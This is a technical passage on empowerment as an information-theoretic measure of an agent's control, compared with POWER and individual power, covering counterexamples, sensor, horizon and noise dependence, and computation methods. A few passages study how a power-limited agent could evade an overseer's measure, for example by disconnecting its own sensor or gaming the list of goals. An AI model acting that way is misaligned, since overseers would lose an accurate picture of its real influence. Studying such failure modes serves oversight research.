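When the doors work, the trajectory shows which of the four rooms the person wanted, which is at most 2 bits of information however rich the environment is. The other 1.70 bits of empowerment come from options this person never uses, such as waiting before going in. When the switches work, the person keeps trying a door that doesn't open, so the trajectory is the same whichever room they want.

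### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation can be high even when the person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that offers two equally likely goals. Nine times in ten it delivers the goal the person pursues, and otherwise it ends in a neutral failure that is the same for both goals. An observer can identify the goal when the interface succeeds and learns nothing from a failure, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The minimum possible at this success rate is 0.531 bits.

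Suppose someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing one goal produces the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the person's goal nine times in ten, and goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the person's rate of attaining their goal falls from 90% to 0%, and the floor drops to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no measure that ignores the labels of goals can guarantee attainment. Empowerment ignores them, so the device that always lights the opposite lamp still has a full bit of empowerment.

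This result depends on the person behaving as before. Someone who noticed the swap could ask for the opposite of what they wanted and again succeed nine times in ten. That is easy with two options but much harder with a keyboard whose hundred keys have been shuffled. The person loses their knowledge of how the controls work in the swap. Individual power accounts for this through its model of human behaviour, whereas POWER and empowerment are calculated as if the agent can make the best use of any controls it has.

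### How often the measures disagree

The toggle board and the scrambled interface are deliberate counterexamples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random worlds of 50 states each, to see how far the measures agree in worlds not designed to separate them. In every state the simulated person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. The person always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

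The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Noise accounted for most of what the trajectories did not reveal. In a third of states, two or more goals also had the same best action, which made them impossible to tell apart.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of states in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. The correlation was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. Empowerment and the floor therefore disagree about roughly one pair in five. In these worlds the floor rises whenever individual power does, so the correlation between empowerment and individual power is also 0.58.

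Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of worlds, and goal revelation and the floor had the same best state in 41.8%. With 50 states, chance would give 2%. Differences in the best state were usually minor, as the state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

These worlds contained no irrelevant switches and no scrambled controls, which made agreement easier. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Real environments have far more outcomes, and most of them are nobody's goal, so the correlations are probably lower.

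### Two certain outcomes or three uncertain ones

Empowerment can also rank states differently from expected reward when every outcome is equally likely to be valuable. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that can reach either of two outcomes with certainty to one that can aim at any of three but hits its target only 77% of the time, otherwise landing on one of the other two. The agent with two outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment, and the agent with three has 0.57 bits. But under their assumptions about rewards, the average reward is 0.80 with two outcomes and 0.95 with three.

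Part of this difference comes from their scaling, which makes rewards vary more when there are more outcomes. If rewards vary equally in both cases, the two certain outcomes are slightly better. But the reversal returns if the agent with three outcomes is a little more accurate and hits its target eight times in ten. The following table compares the measures for that case, with rewards between 0 and 1 for POWER:

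| | Two certain outcomes | Three outcomes, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |
| POWER | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1.26 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0.94 bits |

Empowerment is a third lower with three less reliable outcomes than with two reliable ones, while POWER is slightly higher. Individual power ranks them as POWER does when ζ is 1 and as empowerment does when ζ is 2, because a larger ζ gives more weight to reliability. Which ranking is right depends on how much certainty matters. A surgeon, for example, might reasonably prefer two reliable instruments to three that each fail one time in five.

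### Fine control and uneven rewards

The lower bound on reward assumes that each state's reward is independent of its neighbours', but in a continuous world nearby states usually have similar values. Ji and colleagues imagine K target states packed into a ball of radius ε, where the agent can go straight to any of them. Its empowerment is γ log₂ K bits, which grows without limit as the number of targets increases and is infinite for a continuous range of them. But if moving one unit of distance changes the reward by at most one unit, the expected rewards of any two choices differ by at most 2γε, which is small when the ball is small.

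A thermostat with 1,024 settings between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees gives its owner 10 bits of empowerment if a sensor can distinguish them all. A thermostat with two settings, 5 and 25 degrees, gives 1 bit but makes far more difference to anyone living in the house. Infinite empowerment requires perfectly precise control, so any realistic noise would make it finite. Its value would then depend on the precision of the controls and sensors, but still not on how much the temperature matters.

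The bound also weakens when some states are more likely than others to be valuable. Ji and colleagues show that it is proportional to √λ, where λ is the variance of the reward in the direction in which it varies least. If λ is 0.01 instead of 1, the guaranteed reward falls to a tenth, and if λ is zero, the bound guarantees nothing. They also prove that an agent can have any number of bits and gain nothing from them, for instance if all the outcomes it can choose between are always worth the same. The toggle board with the doors shut is an example, because the person controls only the switches and every setting is equally useless to them.

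### The cost of choosing goals

A defender of empowerment can reply that the other measures avoid these problems only because someone has already decided what matters. That decision can be wrong. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends heavily on the distribution of rewards. If the only rewarded state is one the agent can never leave, that state has the highest POWER.

They solve this by considering every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one state offers a copy of all the useful options of another, it has more POWER than the other in at least as many reassignments as it has less. The resulting ranking doesn't depend on a particular distribution, but it covers only states whose options match in this way. It also counts every reassignment equally, whereas designers choose reward functions deliberately. Even a correct ranking by POWER doesn't determine where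 an agent should go. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which the action that leads to more POWER (0.75 rather than 0.67) is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

Individual power depends on the list of goals in a similar way. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a mistake or deliberate manipulation could distort the list, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others. In a café that serves coffee and eight kinds of tea, a customer has 1 bit of individual power if the goals are "coffee" and "tea", but 3.17 bits if each kind of tea is a separate goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot designed to maximise individual power could game the choice of goals.

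Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding the choice of goals by treating every possible state, or every possible continuation of events, as a goal. But that would make each sequence of switch settings on the toggle board a goal. Without discounting, individual power would then be 9.2 bits when the switches work and less than 5 bits when the doors work, so this would bring back the wrong ranking.

Some evidence suggests that a list of goals can be useful without being accurate. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022), who judges POWER to be a better measure than empowerment, penalised simulated agents for changing their ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The agents acted cautiously and still did their tasks well, even when the auxiliary goals were random. This supports using random goals to discourage side effects, but it doesn't show that they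 would accurately measure an agent's power.

Individual power also requires a prediction of how people would pursue goals that they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial alternative that uses records of what people did. Let p be the share of cases in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q the probability that a trajectory satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. Then

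goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If people attain their own goals 80% of the time and a random goal would be satisfied 20% of the time, goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. The formula gives the same 1.2 bits if the percentages are swapped, so anyone using it must also check that people attain their own goals more often than a random goal would be satisfied. The records must state which goal each person was pursuing, and someone still has to write the list of goals.

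### Comparing resources by their bits

When a resource only adds options, neither empowerment nor POWER can fall, so the two agree. Empowerment is much less reliable for comparing different resources. Access to the switches adds more bits than access to the rooms, and a finer thermostat adds more than a wider range of temperatures. A list that includes money, access and status reflects a rough judgement that these things help people get what they want, and replacing the list with a number of bits discards that judgement.

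Low empowerment is more informative than high empowerment about an agent's power to reach goals. By the chain of inequalities, if an agent has only 1 bit, its chance of attaining a goal, averaged over any sixteen separate goals, is less than one half. It might still be certain to attain one of them, but the number of bits doesn't indicate which.

We can restore some of the missing judgement without listing goals by choosing which variables to include in the description of the world. If the description of the toggle board includes the person's position but not the switches, empowerment is zero when the switches work and 3.70 bits when the doors work. This ranks the two cases correctly, but whoever chose that description had to know that the person cared about the rooms.

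## How the number depends on sensors, states, actions and time

An agent's empowerment has a definite value only after someone has chosen which variables to use, how finely to measure them, what counts as a single action, how far ahead to look, whether the agent may react to events on the way, and whose knowledge of the world to use. Some of these choices are harmless, but others can change which of two situations has the higher empowerment.

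### Merging and splitting states

Let S′ be a detailed description of the outcome, and let Y be a coarser description that treats some of the detailed states as the same. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory,

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; S′)

Anyone who knows S′ can work out Y, so Y cannot contain information about the action that S′ lacks. The inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for the maximum. Merging states can therefore lower empowerment but cannot raise it, and the reverse is true of splitting them.

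Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with 1,000 particles of dust. Each particle is either in the robot's bin or on one of 99 floor tiles, and the robot has time to move every particle to any of these 100 places. The room counts as clean if all the dust is in the bin.

| Description of the room | Outcomes the robot can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or dirty | 2 | 1 bit |
| Number of particles in each place | about 10¹⁴³ | about 475 bits |
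| Place of each individual particle | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 6,644 bits |

The robot, its motors and the room are the same in every row. The extra detail raises empowerment only because the robot can control that detail. If the robot had two programs, one to sweep and one to rest, its empowerment would be at most 1 bit under any description, because empowerment never exceeds the logarithm of the number of action sequences.

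Renaming the states one to one does not change empowerment. Each description can be worked out from the other, so the inequality holds in both directions. Adding duplicate actions does not change it either. In the corner of the grid, for example, the three actions that left the agent in place counted as one.

An agent's sensors also merge states, since the agent cannot distinguish outcomes that produce the same reading. In the box experiment described earlier, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near a box that the agent could push and see. Salge and colleagues point out that if the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same everywhere, as if the box did not exist, even though the agent still moves it. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore seek out the box only if it could see it.

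*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* contrasts two simulations of flocks. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that tried to keep many different future views open flew together in the same direction. In the newer simulation, each of 125 agents tried to maximise its control over its own heading, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The paper attributes some importance to the choice of sensor. But the comparison does not isolate the sensor's effect, because the two simulations also differ in their dynamics and actions, and every agent in the newer one senses only its angle.

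### Descriptions that reverse a ranking

Splitting states cannot lower empowerment, but it can raise it more in one situation than in another. Suppose a dispatcher has either a van or a drone to deliver a parcel. The van can reach any of eight addresses but always arrives at noon. The drone can reach only two addresses but can arrive at any of sixteen times.

| Description of the outcome | With the van | With the drone |
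|---|---|---|
| Address | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Time of arrival | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Address and time | 3 bits | 5 bits |

A dispatcher with the van has more empowerment if only the address counts, but less if the time counts too. Either description can be appropriate, since a furniture shop might record only where its parcels go, whereas a hospital that orders blood needs to know when it will arrive. Unlike the toggle board, where one description consists of switches that nobody cares about, this example has no obviously irrelevant variable to remove.

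Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, examined empowerment in a T-maze, a standard test in which an agent chooses between two arms, one containing cheese and the other a shock. The agent can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, it has 1 bit of empowerment, because going left and going right give the same even odds of cheese or shock, and only visiting the cue gives a different kind of observation. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave and has 0 bits. After it has seen the cue, its three actions have different, predictable results, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues interpret these figures as intermediate, low and high levels of agency.

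They obtained this pattern with four possible observations: cheese, shock, and a cue pointing left or right. The usual software version of the maze also reports the agent's position, which makes 24 possible observations. Going left and going right then produce different observations, so the agent has the full 1.58 bits before it has learned anything, and visiting the cue no longer raises its empowerment. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation about which the agent has preferences, here the cheese and the shock. That restores the pattern, but it makes empowerment depend on the agent's goals, and the measure's main attraction is that it can be calculated without them.

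Some rankings never reverse, whichever states are chosen. If owning a corkscrew adds options and removes none, it cannot lower empowerment under any coarser description, because each description merges outcomes in the same way with or without the corkscrew. An agent with zero empowerment under the most detailed description also has zero under all the others. Two descriptions can rank a pair of situations in opposite orders only if each situation offers something the other lacks, as the van and the drone do.

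### Resolution and noise

As the example of tightly packed targets showed, empowerment in a continuous world is infinite if control is perfectly precise, and noise makes it finite. But Salge and colleagues point out that a simulation with exact physics has no natural noise level, so whoever calculates empowerment has to choose one.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) added random noise to simulations of a pendulum, a bicycle and a gymnast-like robot. When the noise was too small compared with the distances between outcomes, every action sequence counted as having a distinct result, and empowerment was close to its maximum everywhere. Too much noise blurred the results together, and the actions became indistinguishable. Jung and colleagues had no general method for finding a good noise level, so they used trial and error, setting the variance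 to 0.01 for the pendulum and 0.001 for the bicycle. For each task, they also looked for the shortest horizon that had the desired effect and used that.

With these settings, an agent that sought only empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it almost as directly as an optimal controller designed for that purpose. This is good evidence that a useful setting exists, but weaker evidence that the behaviour follows from the pendulum's physics alone, because Jung and colleagues adjusted the settings with that behaviour in mind.

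The choice of noise can also reverse the ranking of two agents, such as a crane that moves a load along a single long track with a signal power of 63 and a small robot arm that moves a tool in three independent directions with a power of 3 in each. The capacity of one direction of movement with signal power P and noise power N is ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

| Noise power | Crane | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.23 bits | 1.50 bits |
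| 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.2 | 4.15 bits | 6 bits |

Once the noise is small, each further fourfold reduction adds about one bit to the crane's empowerment and three to the arm's. Empowerment is therefore higher for agents that can control more directions when the description is very precise, and for agents with greater range when it is rough.

Rounding also limits precision, but it can create artificial differences in empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. If it can step left or right from 1.5, it ends at 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it ends at 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits. This difference is real if the agent's own sensor rounds this way, because the agent can then perceive the result of its choice from 1.5 but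 not from 1.0, but it is an artefact if the analyst rounded to make the calculation easier.

### Keystrokes, tool calls and plans

Suppose a program types on a keyboard with 50 keys, and its sensor shows the contents of a file. If each keystroke is an action, twenty keystrokes can produce 50²⁰ different files, so the program's empowerment over twenty keystrokes is about 113 bits. Now suppose that each action is a call to one of four tools. If only the tool's name counts as the action, empowerment over one call is at most 2 bits. If the action also includes the text passed to the tool, empowerment over one call can be the same 113 bits as for the twenty keystrokes. If the program chooses among eight complete plans, its empowerment is at most 3 bits, even if each plan takes a week and affects a whole company.

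Grouping actions into plans cannot raise empowerment over the same period of time. A plan affects the outcome only through the keystrokes it produces, so the data-processing inequality applies to actions as well as states. But a plan usually takes longer than a keystroke, so ten steps might last two seconds for one agent and several months for another. Their empowerment figures are comparable only if the horizon is measured in time rather than steps.

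Grouping time steps can make a calculation possible. Jung and colleagues needed to look twelve steps ahead for a bicycle with five possible actions at each step, which would have required 5¹², or about 244 million, action sequences. Holding each action constant for four steps reduced the number to 125, but it also reduced the same bicycle's highest possible empowerment from 27.9 bits to 7.0.

The set of actions may also contain part of the solution. The gymnast-like robot hangs from a bar and can swing itself up by applying force at the hips. Full force in either direction was enough to swing up but not to balance upside down, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, a controller they had designed to keep the robot balanced near the handstand position. The agent used it to balance without being told to. This shows that empowerment can select a useful skill, although the researchers had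 supplied the skill in this experiment.

### The horizon

A nearby wall doesn't affect an agent's empowerment if the horizon is too short for the agent to reach it. One step ahead, an agent at the centre of a three-by-three room has 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as an agent in an open field. Ten steps ahead, the agent in the room can reach only nine cells, which gives it 3.17 bits, while the agent in the field can reach 221, which gives it 7.79 bits.

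A very long horizon can remove the differences in empowerment between states. In the ten-by-ten maze, the agent can get from any cell to any other, and it can wait if it arrives early. With 100 steps it can end on any of the 100 cells wherever it starts, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, regardless of walls or how central its position is. Differences last only if some moves are irreversible. For example, an agent in a pit that it can never leave has zero empowerment at every horizon.

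Salge and colleagues call this flattening the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. Very detailed sensors can also cause it. If an agent's sensor reading includes a record of every action it has taken, every action sequence produces a distinct reading, and empowerment is again the same everywhere.

Between these extremes, which of two states has higher empowerment can depend on the horizon. Jung and colleagues calculated the effective number of outcomes, which is 2 raised to the power of the empowerment in bits, for a small world with random transitions. One state had 1.71 effective outcomes at one step and 2.17 at two steps, while another had 2 at both.

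Turner and colleagues object that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. One example is a world with a hub and two side rooms, where each step takes the agent from the hub to a room of its choice, or from a room back to the hub. An agent that starts in the hub has 1 bit of empowerment if the horizon is an odd number of steps, because it can choose which room it ends in. It has 0 bits if the number is even, because it always ends in the hub. These values are reversed for an agent that starts in a side room, so the starting point with more empowerment changes each time the horizon grows by one step.

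Their other objection is that empowerment doesn't measure control over what happens on the way. Suppose, for example, that a traveller spends one night in one of two coastal towns and then stays for good in one of two mountain towns. In one country, each coastal town has a road to a different mountain town. In a second country, each coastal town has roads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit in both countries at every horizon, but only the second country guarantees that a traveller who wants a particular coastal town and a particular mountain town can have both. Turner and colleagues show that POWER correctly ranks the second country higher when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

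### Discounted empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid choosing a single horizon by adding up the empowerment at many of them, with less weight on the more distant ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + … + λᴴE_{H+1}(s)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and H is the length of an episode. In the grid world, empowerment at 32 steps was almost the same in every cell. In the discounted version, the long horizons add nearly the same amount to every cell, so the shorter horizons determine how the cells rank.

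To test discounted empowerment, researchers trained agents to seek empowerment and then measured how quickly the agents learned to reach particular goals. With a single horizon, learning was slower if the horizon was too short or too long. With discounted empowerment, λ = 0.95 worked throughout, and the results changed little for other values. The benefit was clear for simple learning algorithms, but one of the stronger algorithms showed no clear improvement. These experiments support discounted empowerment as a training signal, but they don't test whether it accurately measures an agent's control.

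Discounting also stops the alternation between the hub and the side rooms. With λ = 0.95 and a very long episode, the hub scores 10.26 and a side room 9.74, and the hub stays ahead for every shorter episode. But discounting cannot separate the two countries, because their empowerment is equal at every horizon, which makes their sums equal too. The total is also no longer the capacity of a channel, so a score of 10.26 doesn't mean that an agent in the hub can choose among 2¹⁰·²⁶ outcomes. The score also depends on λ and H.

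Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the agent's influence on the whole trajectory might solve both problems. The traveller would then have 1 bit in the country with two possible journeys and 2 bits in the country with four. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of empowerment counts trajectories, and on the toggle board this made the problem of irrelevant switches worse. Control over the path may matter, but a path contains even more irrelevant detail than its final state.

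### Reacting on the way

Most published calculations are open loop, meaning the agent fixes its entire sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop calculation, later actions can depend on what the agent observes. If the agent knows its starting state and nothing in the world is random, it can reach the same final states either way, because it can predict everything it would observe.

Under uncertainty, an agent that can react to what it senses can have much more empowerment than one that must choose all its actions in advance. Suppose a device has two buttons and two lamps, and a coin toss each morning decides which button lights which lamp. A user who doesn't know the result has two presses and wants to control which lamp lights last. If they must choose both presses in advance, the last lamp is random whatever they choose, so their empowerment over it is zero. If they can see which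 lamp the first press lights, they learn how the buttons work and can choose the last lamp with certainty, which gives them 1 bit.

Closed-loop calculations are harder because the agent chooses among rules instead of sequences. With five actions and five possible readings after the first step, there are 25 two-step sequences but 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 two-step rules. Salge and colleagues expected the two methods to give similar results in most cases, though they cite an example by Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment. An open-loop figure would leave out much of the ability of an agent that reads error messages and corrects its mistakes.

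To leave out the influence of the readings on the actions, closed-loop calculations can use directed information, which adds up the influence of past actions on each new reading:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

In the lamp example, the first press contributes nothing, because the first lamp is random either way. The second contributes up to 1 bit, because the first lamp has revealed the wiring. The sum covers the entire course of events, and researchers sometimes call this kind of influence process empowerment. Tiomkin and co-authors published a method in 2024 that also allows whole sequences of future states instead of a single final state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* adapts this method to groups.

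### Plasticity

Directed information can also be measured in the other direction, from an agent's observations to its later actions. Abel and colleagues call this quantity plasticity. Hadi's report on a seminar by Abel, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, illustrates the two quantities with a violinist improvising with other musicians. Empowerment is how much the violinist's playing influences the other musicians, and plasticity is how much they influence the violinist.

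Abel and colleagues prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment has an upper limit. If an agent takes ten actions and receives ten observations, each with two possible values, the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the information that the actions and observations share, which is at most 10 bits. If 7 bits flow from actions to observations, at most 3 can flow back. An agent can also be low on both plasticity and empowerment, and could then increase either one without reducing the other.

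This limit applies mainly to effective empowerment, the influence that an agent's behaviour produces. An adaptable agent may still have considerable potential empowerment. For example, a violinist who spends an evening following the others could have led them instead.

Like empowerment, plasticity depends on the period of time over which it is measured. At the seminar, Abel said that a language model might have high plasticity within a single conversation, because its output depends on the text so far, but none over months in which nobody updates its weights. Abel and colleagues' version of directed information therefore requires the analyst to specify the interval of actions and the interval of observations to compare.

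### Whose knowledge

Empowerment also depends on which probabilities go into the formula. Wilson and colleagues call it objective empowerment if the probabilities are those of the real world, and subjective empowerment if they are the agent's beliefs. Someone who believes that a disconnected lift button closes the doors has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the doors and 0 bits of objective empowerment. The two figures converge as the agent's beliefs become more accurate.

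An agent may also have accurate beliefs but lack information about the current state of the world. Salge and colleagues report an inequality for this case:

E(no information) ≤ E(partial information) ≤ E(full information)

The last two terms are averages over the situations the agent might be in. For one press of the rewired lamp device, a user who knows nothing about the wiring has 0 bits of empowerment, and a user who knows the wiring has 1 bit. A user with a note that describes the wiring correctly nine times in ten has 0.531 bits. Information therefore increases an agent's empowerment even if its body and surroundings stay the same.

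Wilson and colleagues also want a measure of what an agent can actually do, which they call true empowerment, but they have no practical definition of it. An example by Turner and colleagues shows why such a measure would be useful. An agent at a fork in the road has an astronomical number of possible actions. On the left, half of them lead to one destination and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third destination, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a single dull place.

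The right-hand road therefore has three destinations and 1.58 bits of objective empowerment, while the left-hand road has two destinations and 1 bit. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost never find the two rare destinations on the right, so in practice it has a choice only on the left.

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER doesn't depend on what the agent knows, and the same is true of objective empowerment. For example, some sequence of keys unlocks any password-protected computer, so the objective empowerment of an agent at the keyboard includes everything it could do after logging in, even if it doesn't know the password. Learning the password lets the agent do much more but doesn't change this figure. A calculation that averages over all the passwords the computer might have would show the increase.

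### Whose description should count

The choice of sensors depends on the purpose of the calculation. Predicting the behaviour of an agent that seeks empowerment requires the agent's own sensors and beliefs, because the agent can act only on what it can perceive and estimate. An overseer concerned about an agent's effects needs a description that includes whatever the agent might affect. For the agent that can push a box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits when calculated from the agent's own sensor and up to 7.79 bits when calculated from a camera above the grid. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* recommends stating whether a figure refers to the agent's observations or to the full state of the world.

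The distinction matters more if the agent can change its own sensors. An agent that disconnected its box sensor would lower its sensor-based empowerment from 7.79 to 5.93 bits but could still push the box. A limit on that figure would therefore give the agent an incentive to stop sensing the effects of its actions. The overseer's figure would stay the same, as long as the agent could not also interfere with the camera.

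An agent could also improve its sensors. Klyubin and colleagues simulated the evolution of sensors that maximised empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. According to Salge and colleagues, agents near the centre of the world evolved sensors that roughly located the centre in two dimensions, while the best sensors for agents far away indicated only a direction. Many different arrangements of actuators did equally well. An agent that could redesign itself would therefore change how it describes the world as it moved, and its empowerment values before and after the change would not measure control over the same things.

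One solution is to fix a basic set of actions and treat all other equipment as part of the world. A robot's basic actions might be the signals to its motors, and the state would include whether it has attached an extra arm. The arm then affects empowerment in the same way as a key or a box. The horizon must be long enough for the robot to attach the arm and use it. If attaching it takes three steps, a two-step calculation would leave out what the robot could do with it.

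Defenders of empowerment reply that it is meant to depend on the agent's body. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a property of an agent's embodiment in its world, and argue that evolution should favour sensors and actuators that work well together. Good eyes give a fish in permanent darkness little extra control, but good hearing may give it a lot. A fish and a bat in the same cave differ in what they can sense and do, so a measure of their control should give them different values.

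This is a good defence of the dependence on sensors and actuators, which are facts about the agent. It doesn't cover choices an analyst makes for convenience, such as the horizon, the noise in a simulation or the width of a rounding interval. In an overseer's description, even the list of variables is such a choice, because the agent's sensors don't determine it.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* calls its figures "benchmark-relative rather than universal" and asks researchers to report the horizon, resolution and estimation method, and to use the same resolution for every system they compare. These rules make results reproducible and prevent anyone from changing the description halfway through a comparison, but they don't determine which description to use. Two researchers could follow them and still disagree about whether the van or the drone gives the dispatcher more control,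 because one records only addresses and the other records addresses and times.

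## Computing empowerment and bounding it from above and below

Empowerment has a definite value once the variables, actions and horizon are chosen. If every action has one certain result, calculating it means counting the possible outcomes. If results are uncertain, it means finding the mix of actions that carries the most information. Nobody can do this exactly in rich environments, so researchers use approximations. Anyone who wants to enforce a limit on empowerment has to know whether an approximation might be too low.

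### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the standard method for computing channel capacity in 1972. It requires the complete table of probabilities p(s′ | a), where a can be a single action or a sequence of actions.

1. Give every action the same weight p(a).
2. Work out the mixture q(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a), which is the overall probability of each outcome.
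3. For each action, calculate Dₐ, the KL divergence of its results from the mixture.
4. Multiply each action's weight by 2 to the power Dₐ, rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and return to step 2.

Actions gain weight if their results differ strongly from the mixture. The weighted average of the Dₐ is the mutual information for the current weights, so it never exceeds the capacity. The largest Dₐ is never below the capacity, for a reason given later. Each round therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on the capacity.

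Suppose action A always gives outcome 0, while action B gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. With equal weights on the actions, the mixture gives outcome 0 probability 0.75 and outcome 1 probability 0.25. For A, the divergence is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. For B, it is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits. The capacity lies between the average divergence, 0.311 bits, and the largest, 0.415 bits. Step 4 turns the weights into 0.667 and 0.577, which rescale to 0.536 and 0.464.

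| Rounds completed | Weight of A | Weight of B | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.311 bits | 0.415 bits |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.317 bits | 0.381 bits |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.320 bits | 0.359 bits |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |

In the limit, each action's outcome distribution is log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.322 bits from the mixture, which is the centre of the smallest ball containing both distributions.

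Jung and colleagues stop iterating after a fixed number of rounds or when the estimate hardly changes. It is safer to stop when the gap between the bounds is small, because an estimate can change slowly while it is still far from the true capacity. Salge and colleagues add that no action may start with a weight of zero, because each update multiplies the weights and a zero would stay zero.

Giving every action the same weight can underestimate empowerment, as it does in the corner of the grid. Jung and colleagues describe an agent for which 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment, but equal weights give only about 0.08 bits. In another example, an agent can always choose between two outcomes, but most long action sequences end in a trap. Over five steps, equal weights give the equivalent of 1.14 outcomes instead of 2.

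### Ten steps and ten million sequences

An agent with five moves has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences of ten steps, but on an open grid they lead to at most 221 different cells. If every move works, one can count these cells without listing the sequences, by marking the cells the agent could reach after one step, then after two, and so on up to ten.

If the agent sometimes slips, each sequence has its own probability distribution over the cells. The table then has more than two billion entries for a single starting position, and the algorithm goes through all of them in every round. Jung and colleagues' version for continuous worlds compares every sequence with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Ten steps would require about 95 trillion comparisons, multiplied by the number of random samples for each sequence.

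In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) call channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute". Four years later, Schneider and colleagues still ran their experiments on a grid with five actions, where they could compute it by counting reachable cells or, if the moves had random outcomes, by using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

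### Sampling from a learned model

Jung and colleagues reduced the work in step 3 by drawing random outcomes for each action sequence instead of summing over every possible outcome. They compared each drawn outcome's probability under that sequence with its probability under the mixture. This requires a formula for the noise, which they assumed to be Gaussian (bell-shaped).

Jung and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. Their agent recorded what followed each action, and they fitted the records with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a value together with its uncertainty. They used a separate model for each combination of action and state variable, so a system with three actions and four variables needs twelve models. To predict several steps ahead, they fed the average prediction for one step into the next and ignored its uncertainty.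 They note that this understates the noise, though not by much over the three or five steps they used. Over long horizons, it would make outcomes look easier to tell apart than they are, so the empowerment estimate would be too high.

A cruder approach sorts the outcomes into bins and counts them. Salge and colleagues explain that this fails if the bins are too narrow for the amount of data. Suppose an agent tries each of 100 actions once, and each outcome falls at random into one of 1,000 bins. Most outcomes will have a bin to themselves, so the estimate will be about 6.5 bits of control when the agent has none. Better estimators of mutual information exist, but Salge and colleagues warn against a popular one because it needs a fixed distribution of actions, and the search for the capacity keeps changing that distribution.

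### Linear responses and Gaussian noise

If the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise, and the actions have limited power, water-filling gives the exact capacity. With gᵢ as the gain in direction i, meaning the effect of a push relative to the noise, the capacity is

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), where the powers Pᵢ add up to at most P

Suppose an agent has 11 units of power to divide between two directions with gains of 1 and ¼. The split that maximizes capacity matches how 11 units of water would settle in two connected tanks whose floors are at heights 1/gᵢ, here 1 and 4. The water would settle at height 8, so the first direction gets 7 units of power and the second gets 4. The capacity is ½ log₂ 8 + ½ log₂ 2 = 2 bits. If the agent had only 3 units, all of the power would go to the direction with the larger gain.

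*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) extends this solution to continuous-time linear systems whose sensors show only part of the state. In the paper's example, capacity stays bounded as the control signal gets longer. The effect of old inputs gradually fades, so only the recent part of the signal has much effect on the final reading.

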